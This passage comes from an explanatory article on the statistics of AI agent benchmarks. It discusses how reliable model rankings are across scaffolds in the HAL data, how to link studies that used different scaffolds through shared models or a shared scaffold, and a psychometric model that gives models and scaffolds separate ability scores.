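The researchers checked the combined ranking against four benchmarks that they hadn't used to build it. Its average agreement with them was 0.79, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of HAL scores. The combined ranking did better than the simple average on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons included only six or seven models, and none of the four improvements was statistically significant on its own.

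### How far to trust the estimates

The HAL data were not designed for this analysis. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate reliably how much scaffolds vary, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark each.

The number of models that ran in more than one scaffold matters even more. USACO has 13 models but only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so one model ran in both scaffolds. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models did. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell a strong model from one whose scaffold happened to suit it, and the reliability estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. Hardy and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which starts from mild assumptions about how large each variance is likely to be. They also report variance estimates from a standard non-Bayesian method. Putting those into the formula for SWE-bench Verified Mini gives a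 reliability of about 0.85, compared with 0.54 from the Bayesian analysis.

The estimates are also imprecise where the overlap is better. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. The second interval lies entirely above the first, so it is fairly safe to say that scaffolds agree more on CORE-Bench Hard. The number of scaffolds a benchmark needs is much less certain. The table's 23 for Online Mind2Web uses the paper's median estimate, and the mean estimate would give 16.

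Gringras ran a similar analysis of his safety benchmarks, covering five models, four benchmarks and four conditions (the direct call and three scaffolds). The reliability was 0.251, with an interval from zero to 0.879, which is consistent with almost any conclusion. The estimate rises to only 0.51 for a hypothetical study with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, because the models' order depended so much on the benchmark.

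The formula also assumes that the scaffolds in the data are a random sample of the ones that matter. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity tests, similarly treats the people who scored its answers as interchangeable members of an unlimited pool. That is reasonable for members of the public with the same instructions. HAL's scaffolds are typically one general-purpose agent and one built for the benchmark, and neither was chosen at random. The results might not apply to a choice between Claude Code and Codex, whose developers tune them for their own models. Such tuning would probably make the interaction larger than in HAL's data.

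The estimates also depend on which models are compared. If the models are all about equally good, M is small and the reliability is low, however good the benchmark is. A group of closely matched new models would therefore need more scaffolds than the table shows.

### Linking two studies that used different scaffolds

Suppose one study tests model A in scaffold 1, another tests model B in scaffold 2, and both models score 60%. If both studies also test model C, and it scores 40% in scaffold 1 and 50% in scaffold 2, a reader can estimate that scaffold 2 adds ten points. Model B would then score about 50% in scaffold 1, so model A is probably better.

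The estimate is off by the difference between what B and C gain from scaffold 2. If scaffold 2 adds 16 points to B's score, B would score only 44% in scaffold 1. Using more models run in both scaffolds helps because the differences in their gains average out, but the estimate will still be off if B's gain differs from that average.

With s shared models and plenty of tasks, the reliability of a comparison between A and B becomes

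reliability = M / (M + MS × (1 + 1/s))

The table applies this formula to Hardy and colleagues' variance estimates for two benchmarks. The top row is for two studies that share no models. Nothing corrects for the scaffold's main effect in that case, so it replaces MS/s in the formula. The bottom row is for two studies that used the same scaffold.

| Link between the studies | CORE-Bench Hard | GAIA |
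|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| One shared model | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Four shared models | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Same scaffold | 0.88 | 0.35 |

On CORE-Bench Hard, running all models on the same scaffold removes most of the scaffold's effect on the comparison, because changing scaffolds mainly shifts all scores together. On GAIA, a comparison on one scaffold is still an unreliable guide to how the models would compare on others, because models differ so much in which scaffold suits them. All of these figures are uncertain because the variance estimates behind them are uncertain.

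A simpler way to link the two studies is to share a scaffold. If the second study also runs its models in scaffold 1, a reader can compare A and B there without estimating a correction. The comparison is sound for scaffold 1 if the rest of the setup is the same. A plain built-in agent such as Inspect's react() works well as the shared scaffold because other researchers can run it cheaply alongside the one they prefer.

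Shared models and shared scaffolds link HAL's benchmarks. Nine models ran on all nine benchmarks, and the generalist scaffold ran on eight. The ninth, Online Mind2Web, shares the Browser-Use scaffold with AssistantBench, which also used the generalist. Without such links, no statistical method could determine from the data how scores on one benchmark relate to scores on another.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, links results more broadly by placing models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of ability. When the underlying scores come from different scaffolds, a model's place on such a scale may partly reflect its scaffold.

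*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) gives each scaffold its own ability score. The chance that an agent solves a task depends on the model's ability plus the scaffold's ability, minus the task's difficulty. This makes it possible to predict results for a model and scaffold that nobody has run together, if each appears elsewhere in the data.

In 93% of comparisons on held-out combinations from SWE-bench Verified, the method gave a higher chance of success to the task that the agent solved than to the one it failed. Guessing from each task's average solve rate achieved 85%, so much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

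The method is less accurate at predicting how good a new combination is overall. For 30 held-out pairs on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability was off by an average of 0.79 log odds. That error is far too large for comparing two closely matched models, because it turns a 50% chance of solving a task into a 69% chance.

The sum has no term for the fit between model and scaffold, so it can't predict that models will change order from one scaffold to another. Ge and colleagues warn that leaving this term out may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialized scaffolds. Running the missing combination on a few tasks avoids assuming that fit doesn't matter. In their test, about ten randomly chosen tasks gave an estimate as accurate as the sum's prediction.
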